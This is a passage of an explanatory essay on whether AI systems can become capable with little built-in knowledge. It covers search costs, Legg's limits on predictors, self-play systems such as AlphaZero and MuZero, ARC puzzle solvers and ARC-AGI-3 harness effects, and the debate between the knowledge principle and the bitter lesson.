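| 0 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 40 billion years | 100 |
| 20 | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | 38,000 years | 80 |
| 40 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 13 days | 60 |
| 60 | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 1 second | 40 |
| 80 | $1.0\times10^{6}$ | 1 microsecond | 20 |

The last column applies if the program prints a sequence that the agent must predict. As with the 30-switch lock, the number of mistakes avoided grows linearly with knowledge, while the amount of search avoided grows exponentially. Here the search is pure computation.

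Growth in computing power makes up for missing knowledge slowly. Genewein and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade. At that rate, a blind search can handle programs that are two bits longer each year, so it would take 30 years to match what the designer gains from knowing 60 bits.

These figures apply only to blind search, where a wrong program gives no hint about the right one. Training a neural network is more like opening the lock that clicks when a switch is in the right position, because each small change to the parameters makes the predictions slightly better or worse. Researchers can therefore adjust billions of parameters without trying every combination, but only when the problem provides such hints.

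### What AIXI*tl* costs

Levin search needs a quick way to check solutions, and an agent choosing an action usually doesn't have one. Hutter's AIXI*tl* instead searches, before its first action, for proofs that a program doesn't overestimate its reward. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, it runs every program with such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

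AIXI*tl* therefore does at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates it can verify. But each cycle takes about $2^l \times t$ steps, and the search for proofs takes more. With programs of up to 100 bits, each action takes about $10^{30}$ times as many steps as running one program. With programs of up to a million bits, which is tiny for modern software, that factor has about 301,000 digits.

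### How simple can a very capable program be?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed that there is a limit to what a computer can learn by running a short program. He used a generous definition of learning, in which a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

The proof again relies on flipping the predictor's guesses, which takes only a copy of the predictor and a short extra instruction. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program therefore fails on some sequence whose program is only slightly longer than 1,000 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ must have a complexity of about $n$ or more.

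About $n$ bits are also enough. Legg's example of such a predictor contains one large number, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that go on printing forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and waits until that many of them have printed enough symbols. It then predicts using one that fits the data. Without the number, it would have no way to determine when to stop waiting. The $n$ bits therefore hold a mathematical fact rather than a description of any particular environment. No general method can compute such numbers, so in that respect computing power can't replace the bits.

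The theorem only rules out a simple program that learns *every* sequence up to a high complexity. A simple program can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict any endlessly repeated string, even if the string is a million random bits long.

An important exception is the set of sequences for which some program prints the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps, at least from some point on. This includes any sequence that people could generate in practice. Legg described one short program that learns all of them. After $n$ symbols, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and uses the first one that matches those symbols to predict the next. A simple program can therefore be extremely capable in principle, but after 100 symbols Legg's needs about $6\times10^{60}$ steps to predict the next one.

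Legg notes that his argument still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, since flipping the predicted bit takes almost no time. A simple, fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple and as quick to produce. To learn every sequence in such a class, the predictor must contain more information than the sequences or spend longer on each symbol than they take to produce it. However, the proof's sequence is designed to defeat one particular predictor, and most environments aren't. A simple, fast program could still do well in the environments it meets, but its success would depend on how well its biases fit them.

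The same limits apply to agents, because an agent has to predict its rewards. Legg also proved that above some complexity, no fixed system of mathematics can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of that complexity. He puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Paying for the computation in advance

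A designer can also do much of the computation before the agent needs it and store the results. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with universal prediction. They trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs.

A network trained on enough of this data does best by imitating the universal predictor. Suppose many of the programs start by printing the same ten symbols. If three quarters of them print an A next and the rest print a B, the network minimises its average loss by giving A a probability of 3/4. A universal predictor would do the same, because it gives short programs more weight, and short programs come up more often when the programs are random. The trained network doesn't run or compare any programs, since its parameters already contain an approximate answer.

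To keep the computation finite, Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells, and limited its output to 256 symbols. The programs were written in a language with seven instructions, and each network trained on 64 million sequences. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers made useful combinations of instructions more likely, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that such weighting still leads to a universal prior, but it adds some of the designer's knowledge.

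To test whether such training can work, they also used simpler data, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on a varying number of recent symbols. An exact Bayesian method exists for this data, and the largest networks matched it almost perfectly. No exact answer was available for the random programs, but every type of network beat a rough benchmark calculated from the programs themselves, which the networks never saw. Larger networks did better, and longer programs were harder to predict.

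The training also made transformers, the type of network behind most language models, slightly more accurate on a set of 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they failed badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. LSTMs, an older type of network, did much better. In a later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the exact method has no such problem with length, and that there is no theoretical guarantee for a network outside the range of its training data.

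They also describe a chess network that Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained on 10 million games. A strong chess program, Stockfish 16, had evaluated the positions in those games by looking many moves ahead. The network learned to imitate these evaluations and played strongly without looking ahead. Since it had never seen most of the positions it faced, it can't simply have memorised them. The network was still weaker than Stockfish, but it shows how an agent can use the results of a long computation without repeating it.

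Stored experience takes up space, though. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress images and sound. It reduced image data to 48% of its original size and audio to 21%, compared with 62% for PNG and 30% for FLAC, which are specialised formats. But at two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and the data took up only one. If the model's size counts as part of the compressed data, ordinary compression programs do far better. Small networks can beat those programs even on this measure, but only on kinds of data they were trained on. Chinchilla could adapt quickly to images partly because its parameters already held so much information.

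### Where a trained approximation can fail

A trained network only approximates the universal predictor, so it can be good on average but terrible in particular cases. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* describes how this happens. Suppose the universal predictor assigns a probability of one in a billion to a certain opening sequence of symbols. A network could toss a coin for each of the next million predictions after that sequence, and its average loss would rise by at most a thousandth of a bit, which its developers would hardly notice. But in an environment that always starts with that sequence, the network would be useless for the next million symbols.

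In general, if the network's average loss exceeds the ideal by $\eta$ bits, its extra error in an environment of complexity $K$ can be as large as about $\eta \times 2^K$. With $\eta = 0.001$, this is about 1 for a 10-bit environment and about a million for a 30-bit one. The exact predictor's error limit only triples between the two. Averaged over all environments according to the prior, however, the extra error is less than $\eta$. (This is a recent preprint whose authors drafted the proofs with AI tools and then checked them.)

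Designers can reduce the danger by adding more examples of rare but important environments to the training data. The limit on the error then depends on the share of training devoted to those environments, not on how rare they were originally. But the designers have to know in advance which environments matter.

Some researchers doubt that language models approximate universal prediction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a network can predict text well by exploiting statistical patterns, without weighing programs by their length. Genewein and colleagues themselves cite a study in which leading language models repeatedly violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy, and they attribute the violations to the gap between an ideal predictor and a real one.

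The chess network shows directly that stored experience can save computation, so this dispute mainly affects whether the guarantees apply to language models.

Finding a good compact solution can also be difficult. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions. On one algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that worked on new cases, but standard training methods couldn't find it from a random start.

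### A world larger than the agent

There may always be more to know than a designer can store in an agent. Under what Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the big world hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't learn a perfect policy once and for all, and should instead keep adapting an approximate one.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this from the fact that an agent is part of its environment. The paper treats the environment as a computation that can simulate any program, and the agent as a finite part of that computation. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent there would be a pattern of cells. However large it was, its memory would be finite,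 while the grid is infinite. AIXI avoids this limit only because it has infinite computing power and is outside its environment.

An agent with a memory of $m$ bits can be in at most $2^m$ states. After more than $m$ yes/no observations, there are more possible histories than states, so at least two histories must leave the agent in the same state. The agent can't tell those histories apart afterwards, even if the difference turns out to matter. An agent with limited memory therefore has to choose what to know, and to choose well, it needs some idea of what will be useful.

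Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but they prove this for an objective they define themselves, called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but can be predicted from its past behaviour. An agent that stayed still or acted at random would score badly. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue an ordinary reward. A thermostat, for example, can do its job for decades without learning anything, although the world is much bigger than the thermostat.

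### Why more search isn't enough

Many researchers attribute the recent progress in AI largely to computing power, a view associated with Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". *From AGI to ASI* accepts that more computation allows more search, but warns that simply adding it to brute-force search "fails in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess". According to the paper, the breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, with better priors, rules of thumb, and simplified models that leave most possibilities out.

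A better search method can greatly reduce the computing power needed to look ahead in chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about $3\times10^{15}$ positions. Looking one move further takes a brute-force program about 35 times as much computing power. A method called alpha–beta pruning skips any line of play that can't affect the final choice, and at best it reduces the number of positions to about 100 million. It needs no knowledge of chess beyond the rules and a way to score the positions where the search stops. But it reduces the number that far only if it examines the best moves first, so the program needs a good guess about which moves those are.

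## What have systems built with little knowledge achieved?

Alpha–beta pruning works best with good guesses about which chess moves to examine first. For decades, programmers wrote rules for these guesses by hand, using what strong players knew. Since 2017, programs have learned to make better guesses by playing millions of games against themselves. Results like these are the main experimental evidence that a system can become very capable without starting from human knowledge. The strength of each result as evidence depends on what the designers built in and how much experience and computation the system used.

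### A small AIXI that runs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent that approximates AIXI and runs on an ordinary workstation. AIXI's formula sums over all programs and all possible futures, and the agent replaces both sums with smaller computations.

The agent uses rules that predict the next bit of input from the most recent 32 to 96 bits, depending on the task, instead of using all programs. It averages over all such rules, giving more weight to simple ones, which might look only at the last bit, than to complicated ones that look at dozens. This gives it a miniature version of the universal prior. Before each action, it samples from a few hundred to 25,000 possible futures, depending on the task, instead of considering all of them, and favours the actions that turned out well.

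The table shows what the agent needed for nearly perfect play in some of the tasks.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

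The corridor has only four places, but they all look the same, and the agent took thousands of steps to master it. A game of noughts and crosses lasts at most five moves per player, so half a million cycles is on the order of 100,000 games. The opponent moved at random.

In the tiger game, the agent can listen before it opens a door, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. In a harder version, it can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. The agent averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle in the harder version, but only with enough search. With the same learned model and a cruder planner, which assumed random moves after the next action, it averaged −0.97.

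The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

The designers helped the agent by choosing the memory length, the planning depth and the rate of random exploration separately for each task, because AIXI's own way of deciding when to explore takes too much computation. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because rules about recent bits describe them poorly.

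### Go, chess and shogi without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and began with random moves. A neural network learned from the results to predict good moves and the likely winner, and the program used these predictions to guide a search through 1,600 continuations before each move. It then trained the network to imitate the search's choices, which improved later searches.

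AlphaZero, which followed within months, applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

| Program | Games against itself | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller version | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor, 89–11 |
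| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Won 91% of games against Elmo, a champion program |
| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

Superhuman play clearly did not require human games, but these systems practised far more than a person could. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and the smaller AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games within hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it was slow to learn ladders, a pattern of captures that human beginners learn early.

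A program can still have weaknesses after tens of millions of games. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program of the same family. The opponent won over 97% of its games, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. People could learn the trick too. A program that practises against itself learns about the positions it tends to reach, and KataGo had presumably reached few like these.

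### Marcus's objection, and MuZero's answer

DeepMind's papers described their programs as "starting *tabula rasa*", from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus calls this overstated. He compares the programs with infants, whose minds many of his colleagues think contain a good deal of structure at birth.

DeepMind's game-playing programs, such as AlphaGo Zero, certainly started with knowledge of their environment. DeepMind gave them the complete rules, so they could work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would lead to. The network's design reflected the board's geometry, since it processed the position as a grid and looked for the same local patterns everywhere. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position means the same after a rotation or reflection. People also wrote the tree search, so the programs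 didn't have to discover it.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its network had a rating of about 3,050 when it played the move it ranked highest without searching, and about 5,190 with search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four.

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, searches as AlphaZero does, but without being given rules for calculating the results of moves. It learns a model that takes an imagined sequence of actions and predicts the rewards, the good next moves and the eventual outcome. The model doesn't have to predict the board or the screen, only what matters for choosing an action. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

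The same method worked on 57 Atari games, where MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of a professional human tester. It used 20 billion frames per game, which would take more than ten years to watch at normal speed. A version limited to 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, still scored seven times as much as the tester.

So a system can learn the consequences of its moves well enough to plan with them. But MuZero still had a built-in tree search and networks suited to grids and screens. In board games, it received the list of legal moves for the actual position, though not for the positions it generated during search. It trained in simulators that followed the rules perfectly. MuZero doesn't count against Marcus's broader argument that AI research should pay more attention to what to build in, because its designers removed one piece of knowledge and kept a search method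 that suits almost any game.

Systems have since learned with far less practice. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues built on MuZero in 2021, played each of 26 Atari games for only two hours, the same as the human testers, and its median score was slightly above theirs. It used no recorded human play. It learned more from each frame by training its model to predict its own internal description of the next frame.

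### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test because the world is three-dimensional, different in every game, and mostly out of sight. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use them to mine stone and then iron, smelt the iron, make a better pickaxe and dig deep underground.

DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, was the first program to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play or a series of easier lessons. It learns a model of the game from its own experience and practises on sequences of play that the model generates. The same settings also worked on more than 150 other tasks. In the version that *Nature* published in 2025, it trained on Minecraft for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time, on a single graphics processor. It found diamonds reliably over the course of training, though most individual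 games ended without one. Practised human players can find one in about half an hour, but they already know where diamonds are and how to make a pickaxe.

Here the built-in knowledge was mainly in the task. The researchers rewarded the agent for each of twelve items on the way to the diamond, such as a log, a stone pickaxe and a furnace, so the rewards were in effect a list of instructions. They made each crafting recipe a single action. They also made blocks break faster, because an agent that sometimes acts at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one.

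Dreamer 4, from later in 2025, never played the game during training. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised in its own model of the game. When tested, it found a diamond in 0.7% of its games. Its designers had replaced two months of trial and error with information that people had gathered.

### Puzzles without pretraining

In 2019, François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind.

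CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in 2025, starts each puzzle with a randomly initialized network of about 76,000 parameters and trains it for around 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. Training searches for the shortest description of all the visible grids, which is a practical method related to Kolmogorov complexity. A short enough description usually has to contain the puzzle's rule, so it also fills in the missing grid.

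ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a competition on these puzzles, puts CompressARC's score at about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The lower ARC-AGI-1 figure is for the harder evaluation puzzles. CompressARC has the least data of any system here, only a handful of grids, but its design contains knowledge about the puzzles. The network treats a puzzle the same way when its colours are renamed, its grids are rotated or reflected, or its examples are shuffled, and it has special operations for things that extend along a line. Liao and Gu chose these features because they help solve ARC puzzles.

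A little more data helps a good deal. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, published later in 2025, has 7 million parameters and was trained on roughly a thousand puzzles and many altered copies of them. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026 a model with 76 million parameters and no pretraining had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. ARC Prize lists the large commercial model GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the same kind of puzzle.

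### "Zero data" after trillions of words

*Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes training a language model with no outside data. The model invents short programming problems and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, and the model gets a reward for right answers and for inventing problems that are neither trivial nor too hard for it to solve. It needed only one example to start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

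The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and programming tests rose by about 10 percentage points. The model did better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

But the model came from Qwen2.5, a family that Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens of text, about 70 times as much as talkie's pre-1931 training text, so the "zero" refers only to the last stage of training. The gains were also larger with larger starting models, at about 6 points for 3 billion parameters and 13 points for 14 billion. This fits the view that self-training mostly improves skills a model already has in some form, though larger models might just be better learners.

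### What people bring to a new game

Comparisons with people usually count only the time they spend on the task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much of people's speed comes from what they already know. They built a simple platform game where the player must climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, pick up a key and reach a door. They then changed its appearance without changing the underlying game. Players recruited online were told the controls but not the goal. The times below are approximate averages.

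| Version of the game | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable things | 4 minutes |
| Pictures that suggest the wrong meaning | 6 minutes |
| Ladders and platforms that blend into the background | 5 minutes |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, hiding which things are objects | 7–8 minutes |
| Things of the same kind that look different from each other | 7–8 minutes |
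| All of this information hidden together | Over 20 minutes |

Recognising a key or a ladder helped players, but two very general expectations helped more. Players expected the world to contain separate objects worth investigating, and they expected things that look alike to behave alike. Without these expectations, they wandered about and tried things more or less at random.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program designed to explore. It needed about 4 million actions to learn the original game, or 37 hours at 30 actions per second. Hiding the objects or their meanings made little difference, because the program had never used either. It did worse when similar things looked different, because image-processing networks also rely on similar things looking alike.

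The comparison isn't entirely fair to the program. The human players could already move a character with arrow keys, and even in the hardest version they knew what a video game was. People new to video games would presumably take longer than 20 minutes.

### Efficiency given priors and experience

Chollet built such comparisons into a definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He argued that skill alone is a poor measure, because designers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. ("Priors" here means prior knowledge in general, not just starting probabilities.) Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula for one task is

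$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

All three quantities are shares of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share that the system's initial state supplies. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while it learns, and information it misses counts again if it receives it again. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that the simplest solution to the training examples does not supply.

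In a made-up case, three learners reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Needs many repetitions | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| Starts with most of the solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An observer who saw only the training would rank the last learner first, because it needed the least experience. Legg–Hutter intelligence rewards learning quickly, but unlike Chollet's measure, it gives an agent full credit for reward that comes from knowledge its designer put in. Chollet's measure also covers only tasks that matter to people, so it doesn't average over all computable environments.

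By this standard, AlphaZero's tens of millions of games count heavily against it. CompressARC has almost no experience to count, but a fair score would penalize it for its built-in symmetries. Nobody can calculate that penalty exactly, because the length of the shortest program is uncomputable. The formula also leaves out computation and risk, which Chollet noted could be added later, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it searches $10^{30}$ programs or keeps destroying itself.

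### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's foundation tries to avoid the problem by testing people and machines on tasks that are new to both. The first two ARC sets show the solver everything at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must find out what the actions do, work out the goal, and then reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, expressed hope that the games' scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn by acting.

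According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divided by the number the machine used, then squared. A machine that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns no bonus, and thinking between actions does not lower the score. A low score can therefore mean that the machine solved the games inefficiently, though at launch most models solved hardly anything.

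People solved all 135 games at launch. They lacked prior knowledge only of the games themselves, although The Decoder describes them as having none. The designers deliberately used what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects and simple geometry, and left out language and culture. Losing these kinds of expectations about objects and geometry slowed Dubey's players most.

The best score at launch was 0.37%. A revision in April raised the best launch score to 0.50%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly. The right-hand column of the next table gives results with software that manages the model's memory as its developer recommends.

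| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal is the source for the standard scores from October and November. ARC Prize also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without saying how it ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. The same results page lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

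### Why the same model scores 63% or 100%

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and sends the model's actions back to the environment. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

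TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

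Astra had the same training, and therefore the same prior knowledge, in both arrangements, but it kept more of what it learned in one than in the other. An agent that forgets why it rejected an idea has to test it again, which uses up actions. Extra reasoning made up for part of the loss. According to ARC Prize, Astra's score in the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while in OpenAI's arrangement it was above 98% at both settings.

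A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The settings Astra used, however, contain nothing about any particular game.

### What a high score says about a system that has read everything

The score counts actions inside the game but not the training data, so it measures only part of the experience in Chollet's formula and none of the priors. The result shows that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar small game from very few actions, but not how well it would learn if it knew less.

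Some of the rapid progress may come from practice on similar games. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully made test sets can lose their value as developers target them with training data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and that Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model.

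A player who can state the rules before the first move has learned them somewhere else, so the model was using prior knowledge. Experienced human players do the same, so this doesn't make the performance fake. *ARC Prize 2025* claims more broadly that AI reasoning still depends on how well the training data cover a subject.

There is also evidence that Astra learned during the games. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning, which looks like forming a model from a few observations. But its skill at writing rules and inventing notation presumably came from training, so the games show what a system with extensive prior knowledge can do with little new data.

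### What no experiment has tried

Every system here ended up with a great deal of knowledge, including those that began with very little. Their designers used fewer human examples and relied more on practice, computation or a design suited to the task. The designers also decided what counted as success, even when the agent had to discover what that was.

All of them could also fail safely. After losing a game of Go or dying in Minecraft, a system can start again, and a wrong answer to a programming puzzle does no damage. According to theory, agents can learn by trial and error in environments like these, where they can recover from mistakes. We therefore can't infer from these successes how an agent with little knowledge would fare where its first serious mistake is irreversible.

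The experiments also don't show how little knowledge would be enough. To find out, researchers would have to remove prior knowledge piece by piece from the same learner, as Dubey and colleagues did with people, and measure how much more experience the learner needs without each piece. Published successes don't provide this evidence, because designers seldom report all the systems that started with too little built-in knowledge and learned nothing.

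CompressARC comes closest to having both few facts and little data, but it fails four out of five evaluation puzzles. A better algorithm might do much more with the same grids. EfficientZero cut the practice needed to match a human tester at Atari to two hours. Nobody knows how much further such gains can go.

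## Is general intelligence sufficient without knowledge and access to the world?

People who argue about whether intelligence is enough often have different claims in mind:

- A sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually acquire whatever knowledge it needs.
- It will acquire that knowledge quickly.
- It can work out what it needs without any further contact with the world.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver after a year of daily use. An agent that can run a trial will eventually find out, but it can't finish a one-year trial in a week, however clever it is. It can skip the trial only if the answer already follows from something it knows or can look up.

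### Will it eventually learn what it needs?

The theory of universal agents best supports the claim that general intelligence can suffice without prior knowledge in the case of prediction. A universal predictor eventually predicts any computable source nearly as well as one that knew the source from the start. The guarantees are weaker for an agent that acts, because it may stop exploring too early or enter a trap.

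Even an agent that explores well can't learn about things that have no effect on its observations. If a fire destroyed the only copy of a manuscript and nothing that survives depends on its words, no later investigation will recover them. Genewein and colleagues count incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurements among the fundamental limits of a superintelligence.

Limited precision matters most in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days (an assumed figure). If the forecast starts with an error of $\delta$ and becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, it lasts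 for

$$2\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend it by only 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise by 40.

An intelligent agent will eventually learn what it needs only if its observations contain that information and it survives collecting them.

### Knowledge put in by hand and knowledge acquired

An older dispute in AI concerns how a system should get its knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 conference paper expanded into a 1991 article of the same title, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum proposed the knowledge principle, which holds that a program needs to know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. They added that in unexpected situations, a program must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects, so on their view even flexibility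 depends largely on knowledge.

Lenat's own project, CYC, tried to write common sense down. By 1995, after a person-century of work, people had entered about a million rules and facts by hand, or roughly 40 per person per working day (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). At ten tokens each, they would total 10 million tokens. GPT-1900, the small model trained on old books, learned from about 2,000 times as much text.

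In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton seems to take the opposite view. He argues that general methods that use computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says that researchers who build their own knowledge into a system get better results at first, but progress then levels off. Programs based on massive search won at chess in 1997 and at Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

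The chess example is less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue, which won in 1997, also recognised about 8,000 patterns that its designers had built in, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. But speech and vision have generally followed the trend he describes.

Sutton objects to putting knowledge into an agent by hand, but not to the agent having it. He thinks the world is too complex for people to write down, so designers should build in only methods that can discover its complexity. He wants agents that "can discover like we can". He recommends search and learning, and in speech recognition the learning used huge training sets. His essay therefore doesn't support the idea that computation can replace data.

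The knowledge principle and the bitter lesson are compatible. Today's language models contain a great deal of knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum said a competent system must, and that knowledge came from a general learning method and a lot of computation, as Sutton recommended. Lenat also expected that people would have to enter a large base of common sense by hand before a program could learn much by reading, but that expectation has fared badly.

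Building in some knowledge can still be worthwhile when data or computing power is scarce. CompressARC's symmetries helped it because it had only a handful of grids to learn from. But Genewein and colleagues say that a strong inductive bias, while making learning more efficient, can also limit what the system can ever achieve, however much computing power it has.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton extend the objection to knowledge that a system learns from human text. They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They say agents should instead learn from the consequences of their actions over long periods, with rewards that measure actual results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's resting heart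 rate and sleep, not just from an expert's opinion of its advice. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton used a video of a baby examining its toys to make the same contrast in a lecture.

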